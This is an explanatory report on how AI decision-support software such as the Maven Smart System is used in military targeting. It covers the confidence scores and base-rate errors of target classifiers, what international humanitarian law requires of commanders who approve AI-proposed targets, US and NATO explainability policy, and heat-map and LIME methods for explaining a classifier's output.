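# Explaining Military AI Decisions to Commanders, the Public and the UN Security Council

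## What part does AI play in choosing a target?

In military targeting, armed forces decide what or whom to attack, choose a weapon, carry out the attack and check the result. They have used computers in this process for decades, and over the past ten years machine-learning software has taken on much of the searching and sorting. It labels vehicles and buildings in drone video, merges reports from many sensors, ranks possible targets and suggests which aircraft or missile to send. Such software has reportedly been used in the US war with Iran, in Gaza and in Ukraine.

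People who ask "why this target?" want different things. A commander asks before approving the strike. Investigators, survivors and voters ask afterwards, as may the UN Security Council, the fifteen-member body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. The explanation anyone can give them depends on where in the targeting process the software was used and what it did there.

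### From data to damage assessment

Armed forces divide the targeting process in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses published doctrine, including that of NATO and the US Air Force, into four phases: setting the goals; finding targets, listing them and choosing the means of attack; carrying out the mission; and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap, and staff move back and forth between them.

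Target selection relies on satellite images, drone video, radar returns, intercepted communications and documents. For years, the military had too few people to review them all. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody ever watched the footage. The technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. The military uses computer vision, software that finds and labels objects in pictures, to work through that backlog.

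AI has played little part in setting goals so far. Blanchard and Bruun regard its use there as more aspiration than practice, though wargames that use AI may influence the goals planners choose.

AI software can propose a person as a target by comparing data on that person's daily habits with data on people already under suspicion. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems are the best-known reported cases of software that proposes targets. Software can also rank candidates by priority, which determines what analysts look at first and what they may never reach. Language models have started to appear in attack planning, and one US start-up has advertised a chatbot that helps choose a munition for a given target. Some commentators hope that using AI to make better maps of critical infrastructure will improve estimates of civilian harm.

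During the mission, software tracks the target and shows which weapons are available and suitable. Afterwards, it can help assess the damage. An image of a collapsed building shows that the weapon hit, but not whether there were rockets or families inside, so the assessment may not reveal that the target was misidentified.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Nearly everything above is decision support. An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions to a person, who makes the decision. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapon systems. Decision support can be used throughout the targeting process, but autonomous weapon systems operate only in the execution phase, using target types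 that people fixed beforehand.

Autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems also differ in how an error leads to harm. An autonomous weapon system that misclassifies a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same error, no attack follows until a person accepts the label and acts on it. That person is a safeguard only to the extent that he or she can tell a bad output from a good one.

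The same machine can fall into either category. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator orders the engagement, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the category depends more on configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements than on the equipment.

The word "support" is also open to question. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, use the term because it is widely used, but warn that it assumes a benefit when in many instances the software seems to reduce the human role. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue from reported Israeli practice that these systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude meaningful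 human involvement in decisions with legal weight. If they are right, the commander's own reasons will often explain only part of the choice. An officer who approved a target from a list without weighing the evidence afresh can explain the approval, but a full explanation of the choice must also cover how the target got onto the list.

### Maven Smart System

The system with the fullest public record is probably the US Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform that the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir stepped in soon after. The wider programme is still called Maven and includes separate models that automatically recognise targets. Their detections go into Maven Smart System, where people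 work with them. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command had the platform by March 2026. NATO had acquired its own version a year earlier, according to the defence publisher Janes.

A user works from a map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had 179 data sources feeding its version in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Computer-vision models scan the satellite and drone feeds and mark possible targets on the screen with yellow boxes. Analysts review the labels. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then selects a detected target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, showing the time to strike, distance and fuel for each. The user picks one, orders the strike and follows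 the effects in the same interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said staff used to do this across eight or nine separate systems.

A single mark on the combined map may represent a satellite image, a radio intercept and an old database entry, but it doesn't show which of them it came from or how old each one is. To find out, someone has to open the underlying records, assuming the platform has kept the link to them.

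Palantir's documentation lists six basic capabilities: battlespace management, target management, planning and execution with AI, computer-vision detections, help with disclosing intelligence to allies, and generative AI. The platform reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, but it extrapolated that figure from Palantir's own claim that the user base doubles every six months.

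The reported gains in speed are large, but the evidence for them is of mixed quality. CSIS credits Maven Smart System with helping US forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. An assessment of exercises that the US 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024 found that about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war, though this compares exercises with a war. The largest claimed gain comes from the vendor, Palantir. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports the company's technology chief as saying that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours.

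Fifty people working eight-hour days for ten days put in 4,000 hours, which is four hours per strike for 1,000 strikes. One person planning the same number in four hours has a little over 14 seconds per strike. Others may vet the targets before or after that step, and Sankar denies that AI picks them, but a planner with 14 seconds will not ask for reasons. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but the figures it cites all measure speed or headcount, not how many labels were wrong.

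Large language models are the newest layer. These neural networks, trained on huge amounts of text, can summarise documents, answer questions and draft plans. Palantir connects them to the platform through a product called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. The Maven Threads tool works on documents that users upload, Maven Agent Studio supplies interactive assistants, and Maven Logic lets users build functions on top of a language model without writing code. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections, find patterns in them over time and help analysts develop courses of action. An anonymous official at the same agency told Manson that they make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

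The first of these models in Maven was Claude, from the AI company Anthropic. Scientific American said that Claude summarises information for the department and that "it can’t pull a trigger". That is true, but summarising involves selecting what to include, and an officer who reads three sentences instead of forty reports relies on that selection.

Maven no longer uses Claude. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying all the Maven work had moved to other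 models "months ago". Michael also said that Maven users had tried xAI's Grok and newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT. In October Sankar gave a longer list, which included Google's models and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose parameters anyone can download. His list covered the whole Pentagon, so it does not show which models run inside Maven.

Replacing Claude in Maven matters to anyone who later wants an explanation. Claude was reportedly used through Maven during the war in Iran. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that, according to two people familiar with the matter, Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude. One of those people said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. An investigator who today repeated a request from the first week of that war would be testing a different model, quite possibly with different prompts.

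### What a classifier computes

A target classifier is a model that assigns an object, place or person to a category such as "military vehicle" or "combatant". Most modern image classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. The network takes in a picture as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, and makes a simple adjustment, such as turning every negative sum into zero, before passing the results on. The last layer produces one raw score for each category.

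Engineers train the network instead of writing its weights by hand. They run labelled examples through it, measure how far the output is from the correct label, and let a program adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times. The finished model contains no written rule that tanks have turrets.

To turn the raw scores into something readable, designers commonly use this formula, in which $z_k$ is the raw score for category $k$:

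$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the raw scores are 3 for "military vehicle", 1 for "lorry" and 0 for "bus". The formula turns these into about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier attaches the 0.84 to its output as the confidence score. It looks like a probability because the formula forces the results to add up to one. For the same reason, a picture of an ambulance gets scores that add up to one across those three categories, even though none of them fits.

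A confidence score equals the chance of being right only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 84 in 100 of all the outputs scored 0.84 are correct. Engineers can check this on test data, where they know the right answers, but the result often doesn't hold in war because the mix of things in front of the camera changes. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of military vehicles and, by mistake, 5% of civilian ones. On a test set that is half military, 95% of the flagged vehicles are military. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is military, the classifier flags 95 of the 100 military vehicles and 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones out of every 10,000, so only about 16% of the flags are right. A given picture still gets the same score in both places, because the model's weights have not changed.

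When a system scores people, the problem starts with the training data. If the training examples are people whom an intelligence service suspected, a high score means that someone resembles those suspects. Calibrating the scores against the same list cannot show whether the suspects were combatants.

Interpretability and explanation are different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand the inner workings of a model. An older, rule-based system can be highly interpretable. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that computes an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, which any officer can follow. An explanation is an account, given to a particular audience, of why a system or the people using it reached a particular result. Staff can explain a strike carefully without understanding the inner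 workings of the network that flagged the target, and they can use an interpretable model without explaining its results to anyone.

### Three sources of opacity

Outsiders, and many insiders, cannot see how these systems reach their results. Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper on machine-learning algorithms distinguishes three reasons for this, each of which calls for a different remedy.

Deliberate secrecy is the most obvious kind of opacity. Armed forces classify their systems and companies guard their products. Nadibaidze and colleagues found it hard even to identify which technologies were in the systems they reviewed, and CSIS had to draw on demonstration videos, a journalist's book and unpublished Palantir documents to describe Maven. Whoever holds the information could end this secrecy at any time by releasing it, or by showing it to someone with a security clearance.

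Even with the full code and weights of a classifier, most generals, judges and diplomats would lack the technical knowledge to make any use of them. Training helps, and so does having an independent expert to advise them.

Another obstacle, even for experts, is the mismatch between the model's workings and human reasoning. An analyst can justify a label by pointing to a gun barrel and wide tracks, but the network computes its label from millions of weights together, and most of the intermediate numbers correspond to nothing an analyst would name. Blanchard and Bruun note that few methods exist for judging when and how such systems might fail. Researchers have tools that partly explain a network's output, but neither disclosure orders nor training courses will remove the problem.

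The three are easy to confuse, and the confusion is sometimes convenient for governments. A government that says "nobody can explain a neural network" may be right about the weights, but it may also be withholding facts that are only secret, such as the date of the satellite image and the name of the officer who checked it.

### Four questions in one

Suppose a missile destroys a warehouse that turns out to have been full of flour. Someone who asks "Why was this target chosen?" may be asking about the model, and which features of the image led to the label "weapons depot" and a score of 0.91. They may be asking about the data, such as where the image came from, how old it was, and whether someone had entered the site in a database years before as belonging to an army. They may be asking about the procedure, including how a label became an entry on a strike list, what score that required,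 who had to check it and how long they had. Or they may be asking about the human decision, including what the commander knew and believed, and why that seemed sufficient reason to attack.

A truthful answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. The classifier may have worked as designed on a picture that was six years out of date. Or the picture may have been current but the label wrong, and a reviewer with only 14 seconds may have approved the label. An engineer can explain to the flour merchant's family how the classifier produced a score of 0.91 without explaining why an officer thought that was high enough.

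## What must a commander understand before approving a target that AI proposed?

An officer who decides that an AI system's score of 0.91 is high enough to bomb a warehouse makes a legal decision as well as a military one. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, places the same duties on the people who plan and approve attacks whether a scout or a neural network found the target. The targeting rules don't specify how well a commander must understand the software, so this has to be worked out from the decisions they require the commander to make.

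### The targeting rules

The main treaty on targeting is Additional Protocol I, added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but both accept its most basic targeting rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

Under the rule of distinction in article 48 of Additional Protocol I, armed forces must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Under article 52, a building is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If there is doubt about a house, a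 school or a place of worship, the attacker must presume that it is civilian.

A commander who receives the label "weapons depot" needs to know what the label is based on. A classifier trained on pictures of depots detects buildings that look like depots, and a building that an army emptied last year still looks like one. The legal test depends on the building's use and on present circumstances, so the commander also needs the date of the image and some evidence of what is inside now. The gap between what the system measures and what the law requires is wider for people. Direct participation in hostilities depends on what someone is doing, and a score that measures resemblance to past suspects is not evidence of any particular act.

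Article 57, on precautions in attack, requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. They must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian.

To verify a recommendation, a commander has to know what staff have already checked and which sources they checked it against. Two marks on a map count as one piece of evidence if both come from the same satellite image. Before accepting a proposed weapon, the commander also needs to know how the system ranked the options. If Maven Smart System ranks aircraft only by the time to strike, distance and fuel that it displays, its top option may not be the one that endangers the fewest civilians.

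If civilian harm remains likely after all feasible precautions, the rule of proportionality applies. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties. Commanders treat the estimate as one source of information among others. To use it properly, they need to know whom it counts, such as whether the population data predate the war and whether anyone has added families recently displaced into the area. The estimate does not cover military advantage, which depends on a campaign plan that may have changed that day, and there is no agreed formula for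 weighing civilian harm against that advantage.

### The reasonable commander

Courts judge these decisions on the information available at the time. In the classic case, the German general Lothar Rendulic laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. A US military tribunal at Nuremberg found that the destruction was not really needed militarily, but it acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked urgent given the facts he had.

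An honest mistake does not always excuse a commander, however. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. On proportionality, the judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her". A commander who meets this standard may still turn out to be wrong. Criminal liability has further requirements.

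If the targeting software has kept the link between a mark on the map and the original image, a commander can check the image's date in a click or two, and one who never looked will find it harder to argue that the information was unavailable. How much checking is reasonable also depends on the time available. An officer defending a base against incoming rockets has seconds, while one working through a list of fixed buildings can usually take longer, unless headquarters has set too fast a pace.

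The ICRC describes a person who launches an attack solely on the basis of a system's output as a "human rubber stamp". Such a person has not assessed whether the attack is lawful, because that requires considering all the information reasonably available, including the output. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a US congressional hearing on 16 September told lawmakers that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

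### Sullivan's case for explanations

Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, doubts that even a commander with plenty of time could apply these rules to the output of a neural network. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), he argues that explanation is built into IHL because whether an attack was lawful often depends on the reasons the attacker can give for it. A commander who doesn't know the basis of a recommendation has no such reasons to give.

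Sullivan is most hopeful about distinction. Software that finds patterns in large amounts of data may well identify enemy equipment more accurately than people do. It is harder to judge civilians who may be taking part in the fighting. A US Navy legal handbook notes that international law has no definition of direct participation, and tells combatants to make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available. Sullivan thinks that is hard if the relevant facts are inside a model and the commander has seen only its conclusion.

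His objection on proportionality is more fundamental. He grants that software may estimate civilian harm very well, but military advantage changes with the course of the war and the commander's aims. Germany has stated that military advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. Canada requires an honest and reasonable expectation that the attack will contribute to the operation. If a system weighs harm against advantage internally and returns a recommendation, the commander doesn't know what weights it used and has lost control of the assessment, perhaps without noticing.

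On precautions, Sullivan argues that nobody can properly verify a target without knowing which information led to the recommendation and how much weight each piece had. He adds that lawyers have read the duty of constant care as requiring "situational awareness at all times". In his view, that includes knowing the original estimates of harm and advantage, and knowing that both go out of date.

### Sources that nobody can look inside

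Commanders have always relied on sources they can't inspect. A ship's captain acts on a radar contact without following the signal processing, and an intelligence officer uses an informant's report without access to the informant's memory. An analyst who has studied aerial photographs for twenty years may recognise a rocket launcher well before they can explain how.

Relying on such sources can be reasonable, and armed forces have ways to manage the risk. NATO intelligence staff grade a source's reliability from A (completely reliable) to F (cannot be judged), and separately grade the credibility of each report from 1 to 6. They could grade a classifier as well. If it has been right 98 times out of 100 in conditions like the current ones, the commander has good reason to believe it, and demanding to see its reasoning would hold it to a standard that informants do not meet.

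This is a good answer for labels that someone can check. A vehicle is or isn't a tank, so testers can count the classifier's errors. The answer doesn't work for proportionality, because there is no authoritative record of which attacks were "excessive". Nobody can measure how often a system gets that right, so a track record can't replace reasons. Direct participation is an intermediate case, because investigators may be able to establish what a person did, but whether it amounted to taking part in hostilities is a legal judgement. Sullivan's argument is stronger on both questions. Software should therefore give the commander the facts and estimates that go into the judgement, with their sources, and leave the judgement to the commander.

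Even for tanks, the comparison with an informant is imperfect. A handler can ask an informant "Did you see the rockets yourself?" and learn that a cousin saw them in March. An ordinary image classifier returns a label and a score, and can't answer follow-up questions.

The AI system's reliability may also be harder to establish. The ICRC warns that training data can quickly lose their value once a conflict begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. An army that learns that drones are looking for lorries under camouflage nets will stop using nets, or put them over something else. A score of 98 out of 100 on last year's test range then no longer shows how accurate the system is in the current war.

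A flaw in a classifier recurs wherever the same kind of image does, whereas an informant with a grudge corrupts a handful of reports. The ICRC points out that when several decision-support systems feed into one planning process, an error in one can cascade through the rest. Ordinary planning has some protection against this because many people with different expertise check one another, as Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, observes in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A commander who replaces those planners with one system loses those checks.

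So the reply holds only if someone knows how reliable the system is in this place, against this enemy, now. A simple calculation shows that this condition is hard to meet.

### The 585 flagged buildings

Suppose a district has 10,000 buildings, and 100 of them are military. A classifier finds 90% of the military buildings and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 90 military buildings and 495 civilian ones, so if a force struck every flagged building, about 85% of the buildings it hit would be civilian. False alarms outnumber correct flags because military buildings are rare, as military vehicles were in the road example.

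The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is

$$P(\text{military} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{h\,b}{h\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of all buildings that are military (the base rate), $h$ is the share of military buildings that the classifier flags and $f$ is the share of civilian buildings that it flags. Here $h = 0.9$, $f = 0.05$ and $b = 0.01$, which gives 0.009 divided by 0.0585, or about 0.15.

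Without this figure, a commander can't sensibly decide how much more checking a flagged building needs. IHL sets no numerical threshold of certainty, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt it allows. But it is hard to see how a reasonable commander could treat a flag as verification when most flags are wrong.

Even an accurate explanation of a single flag cannot tell the commander how likely the flag is to be right. Suppose the classifier flagged a building because of a tall aerial on the roof and lorries parked at the back. Now move the same building to a garrison town where half of the 10,000 buildings are military. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, the classifier would flag 4,500 military buildings and 250 civilian ones there, and about 95% of its flags would be right. The explanation and the score for this building would be identical in both places, even though the share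 of correct flags differs. That share depends on the proportion of buildings in the district that are military and on the classifier's error rates over many buildings, and an explanation of one flag includes neither.

The explanation can still help an analyst catch an error. An analyst who learns that the system flagged a building because of an aerial and some lorries may recognise it as the local radio station. Experiments are needed to establish how often people catch errors this way. But the explanation only helps with checking one building, and the commander also has to know how much checking the whole list needs.

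The value of a second check depends on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose analysts check all 585 buildings against intercepted communications that played no part in the original flag, and they confirm 90% of the military buildings and mistakenly confirm 10% of the civilian ones. The list would then hold 81 military buildings and about 50 civilian ones, so 62% of it would be right. Another independent check of the same quality would raise that share to about 94%, but the whole process would have missed 27 of the district's 100 military buildings. If the analysts instead look at the same image and treat the same aerial as suspicious, they may confirm all 585 buildings, and the list would be no better than before. The paperwork would look much the same in both cases, because every building on the list would have a signature beside it.

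Nobody in a real war knows the base rate exactly, but staff can still estimate what share of flagged buildings are military by taking a random sample and investigating it thoroughly by other means. If they check 60 and find 9 to be military, the best estimate is 15%, and the true share probably lies between about 8% and 26%. That range is precise enough to show that a flag alone isn't sufficient grounds to approve a target, and nobody has to understand the network to work it out. The staff would have to repeat the check when the software, the district or the enemy's habits change.

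### Review before a system is fielded

Much of this information should exist before a commander sees the system. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC maintains that the article covers targeting platforms, even though a government might not consider them weapons, because software that influences how forces use their weapons is part of the "method" of warfare. It calls for legal reviews of such decision-making systems.

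A review of this kind could establish what the labels mean, how the developers tested the model and where it fails. It can't supply the base rate in a district that nobody had thought of attacking when the review was done. It may also go out of date quickly. For example, a review of Maven when it used Claude would not cover the models that have since replaced Claude.

### What written policy requires

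The best-known policy text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to use appropriate technologies and data sources that are transparent, auditable and "explainable by relevant personnel". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

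The clause requires less than it appears to, because it doesn't identify the personnel who must be able to give the explanation. An engineer at a test centre might qualify, so the designers could comply even if the officer approving a strike received no explanation. The word "appropriate" and a link to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement allow further latitude. Separate provisions require the operator's screen to be readily understandable, but the example they give concerns which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Operators could understand that division without knowing why a building is on the target list.

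The directive's rules on testing come closer to what a commander needs to judge the 585 buildings. Systems must work as anticipated in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, and the armed services must monitor whether changes in the design or the environment make new tests necessary. These tests can supply the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but intelligence staff would still have to estimate the base rate.

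The larger problem is that the Department of Defense directive excludes any system that is not a weapon system, which on a natural reading leaves out a platform that only recommends targets to a person. The directive also reprints the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which are broader. The "Traceable" principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates. This covers decision support too, though in very general terms.

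NATO's original AI strategy included the principle of "Explainability and Traceability", which calls for military AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Sullivan criticizes the alliance's revised strategy for recommitting to the principles without setting any goal for explainability. He makes a similar point about the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States and other countries adopted in 2023. The declaration calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, but never mentions explainability. Sullivan considers this a retreat because the declaration covers how people built the model but not the model itself.

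His criticism is a fair reading of the text, but the loss may be smaller than he thinks. The Declaration also asks states to train those who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limitations. Understanding the system's limitations well would help the officer with a list of 585 buildings more than an explanation of why it flagged any one building.

The ICRC treats autonomous weapons and decision-support systems differently. It wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose users cannot "understand, predict and explain" how they function and what effects they will have. Users would need to know how the sensors work, what the target profile is and how the weapon might go wrong in the circumstances. Users who lack this understanding can't control the weapon's effects, the ICRC argues, and that makes the weapon indiscriminate by nature. For decision support,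 the ICRC insists that a person make the legal determination, with the software's output as one input. The difference makes sense because a person who receives a recommendation can still look for other evidence, but it makes less sense the less that person scrutinizes the recommendation before approving it.

None of this wording requires anyone to tell the approving officer what share of the flags in a given district were correct.

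### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

The American text may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version had been publicly reported by early December. That is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The 2023 text is the latest publicly known version, and it is unclear whether the phrase "explainable by relevant personnel" will be kept or has already been dropped.

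The memorandum gives the drafters no particular reason to keep it. It requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines each term, but it doesn't list explainability. The closest term is controllability, which means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. People can do that without knowing why the system produced a given result. However, the White House also ordered standard methods for testing and evaluating AI, which could produce the error rates that commanders lack. The memorandum also keeps commanders accountable, though the passage that does so is mainly about civil liberties and privacy.

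In June the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations. He assumed that the directive will cover decision support, which is in dispute. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to write rules for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" on the use of force. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes widening the directive differently, by counting targeting software as an autonomous weapon system if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would still exclude the most common arrangement, in which software proposes a target and an officer approves it.

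A wider scope would also extend the directive's ambiguous central requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no agreed definition, and the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level varies with the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to make the requirement more specific. Its draft of the defence bill would require means of intervention, adequate monitoring data for the people in control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It is unclear what a record of a neural network's "logic" would contain.

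## How do researchers explain what a target classifier has done?

A record of a neural network's "logic" could take two forms. Researchers can describe how the finished network behaves, for instance by altering a picture and watching the score change, or they can try to work out what the numbers inside it represent. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, call the first aim post-hoc interpretation and the second transparency. Most established methods are post-hoc. They are separate from the model and explain its output after the fact, because the model itself is not readable.

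Many post-hoc explanations are feature attributions, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. A part may be a single pixel, a patch of the image or a recognisable object such as a lorry.

### Heat maps

Software can calculate how much the raw score for a category would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. That slope is a partial derivative, and the slopes for all the pixels make up the gradient. A gradient heat map colours each pixel by the size of its slope:

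$$m_i=\left|\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ and $z_k$ is the raw score for category $k$. Engineers use nearly the same calculation to adjust the weights during training, so it takes a fraction of a second. The result often looks like scattered speckles because no single pixel matters much.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives a smoother picture. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers slide small pattern detectors across the image. Each detector in a late layer produces a small map of where its pattern appeared. One map might be strong over wheels and another over foliage. Grad-CAM averages the slope of the score over each map to get a weight for it, adds up the weighted maps and throws away anything negative:

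$$w_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_u \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial M^c_u},\qquad H_u=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c\,M^c_u\Big)$$

$M^c_u$ is the value of map $c$ at position $u$, and $n$ is the number of positions. If the wheel map has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.9 at a spot on a lorry, and the foliage map has a weight of −1 and a value of 0.5 there, the heat at that spot is 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.3. The maps may be as small as seven squares by seven, so the software stretches the result to cover the photograph, and the analyst sees soft coloured blobs.

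Both methods measure the slope at the picture as it is, and that can miss something important. Imagine that the score climbs from 0 to 1 as a gun barrel's brightness rises from 0 to 0.5, and then stays flat. In the real picture the barrel has a brightness of 1, where the slope is zero, so a gradient map leaves it dark even though the barrel produced the whole score. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline picture $x'$, usually a black one, turning it step by step into the real picture $x$, and averaging the slopes along the way:

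$$a_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

where $f$ is the score and $t$ runs from the baseline (0) to the real picture (1). The barrel's slope is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 1, the brightness changed by 1, and the barrel gets a credit of 1. Across all the pixels, the credits add up to the difference between the score for the real picture and the score for the baseline.

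### Hiding parts of the picture

Computing gradients requires access to the inside of the network, which a manufacturer may refuse. An outsider who can only run the classifier can still cover parts of the picture and see how the score changes. A method called RISE does this thousands of times with random masks, then colours each pixel by the classifier's average score on the copies in which that pixel was visible.

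In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), the German defence electronics company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB try RISE on a ship classifier. They trained the classifier on the 20 best-represented classes in the Jane's database of fighting ships and showed it a photograph of a whaling vessel. The classifier gave 28% to "training ship", which they counted as more or less civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat", which is military. The heat map for "patrol boat" was strongest over the bow. In the accompanying scenario, an officer looking through a submarine's periscope zooms in on the bow, recognises a whaling harpoon and avoids the vessel.

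This example illustrates well what an explanation might do for an officer, but the officer is fictional and the staff picked the photograph. They did not test how often such heat maps help. The low scores had already shown that the network could not confidently identify what was in the photograph, so an officer might have zoomed in without a heat map.

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, also hides parts of the input, but it then fits a simple model to the results. Consider a classifier that scores a building as a military headquarters. The picture shows an antenna (A), vehicles (V) and a fence (F), and an analyst runs the classifier on eight copies with different things visible:

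| Visible | Nothing | A | V | F | A and V | A and F | V and F | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

LIME looks for the simple model $g$ that comes closest to the classifier's scores $f$ on these copies:

$$\min_g\ \sum_s \pi(s)\,\big(f(s)-g(s)\big)^2+\Omega(g)$$

The weight $\pi(s)$ is larger for copies $s$ that resemble the original picture, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty for complicated models. With equal weights and a plain weighted sum, the best fit is $0.025+0.30A+0.45V+0.05F$, where each letter is 1 if the feature it stands for is visible and 0 otherwise. The fit gives 0.825 for the full picture, below the real score of 0.90, because a sum cannot represent how the antenna and the vehicles reinforce each other. Separately they raise the score by 0.20 and 0.30, but together they raise it by 0.70.

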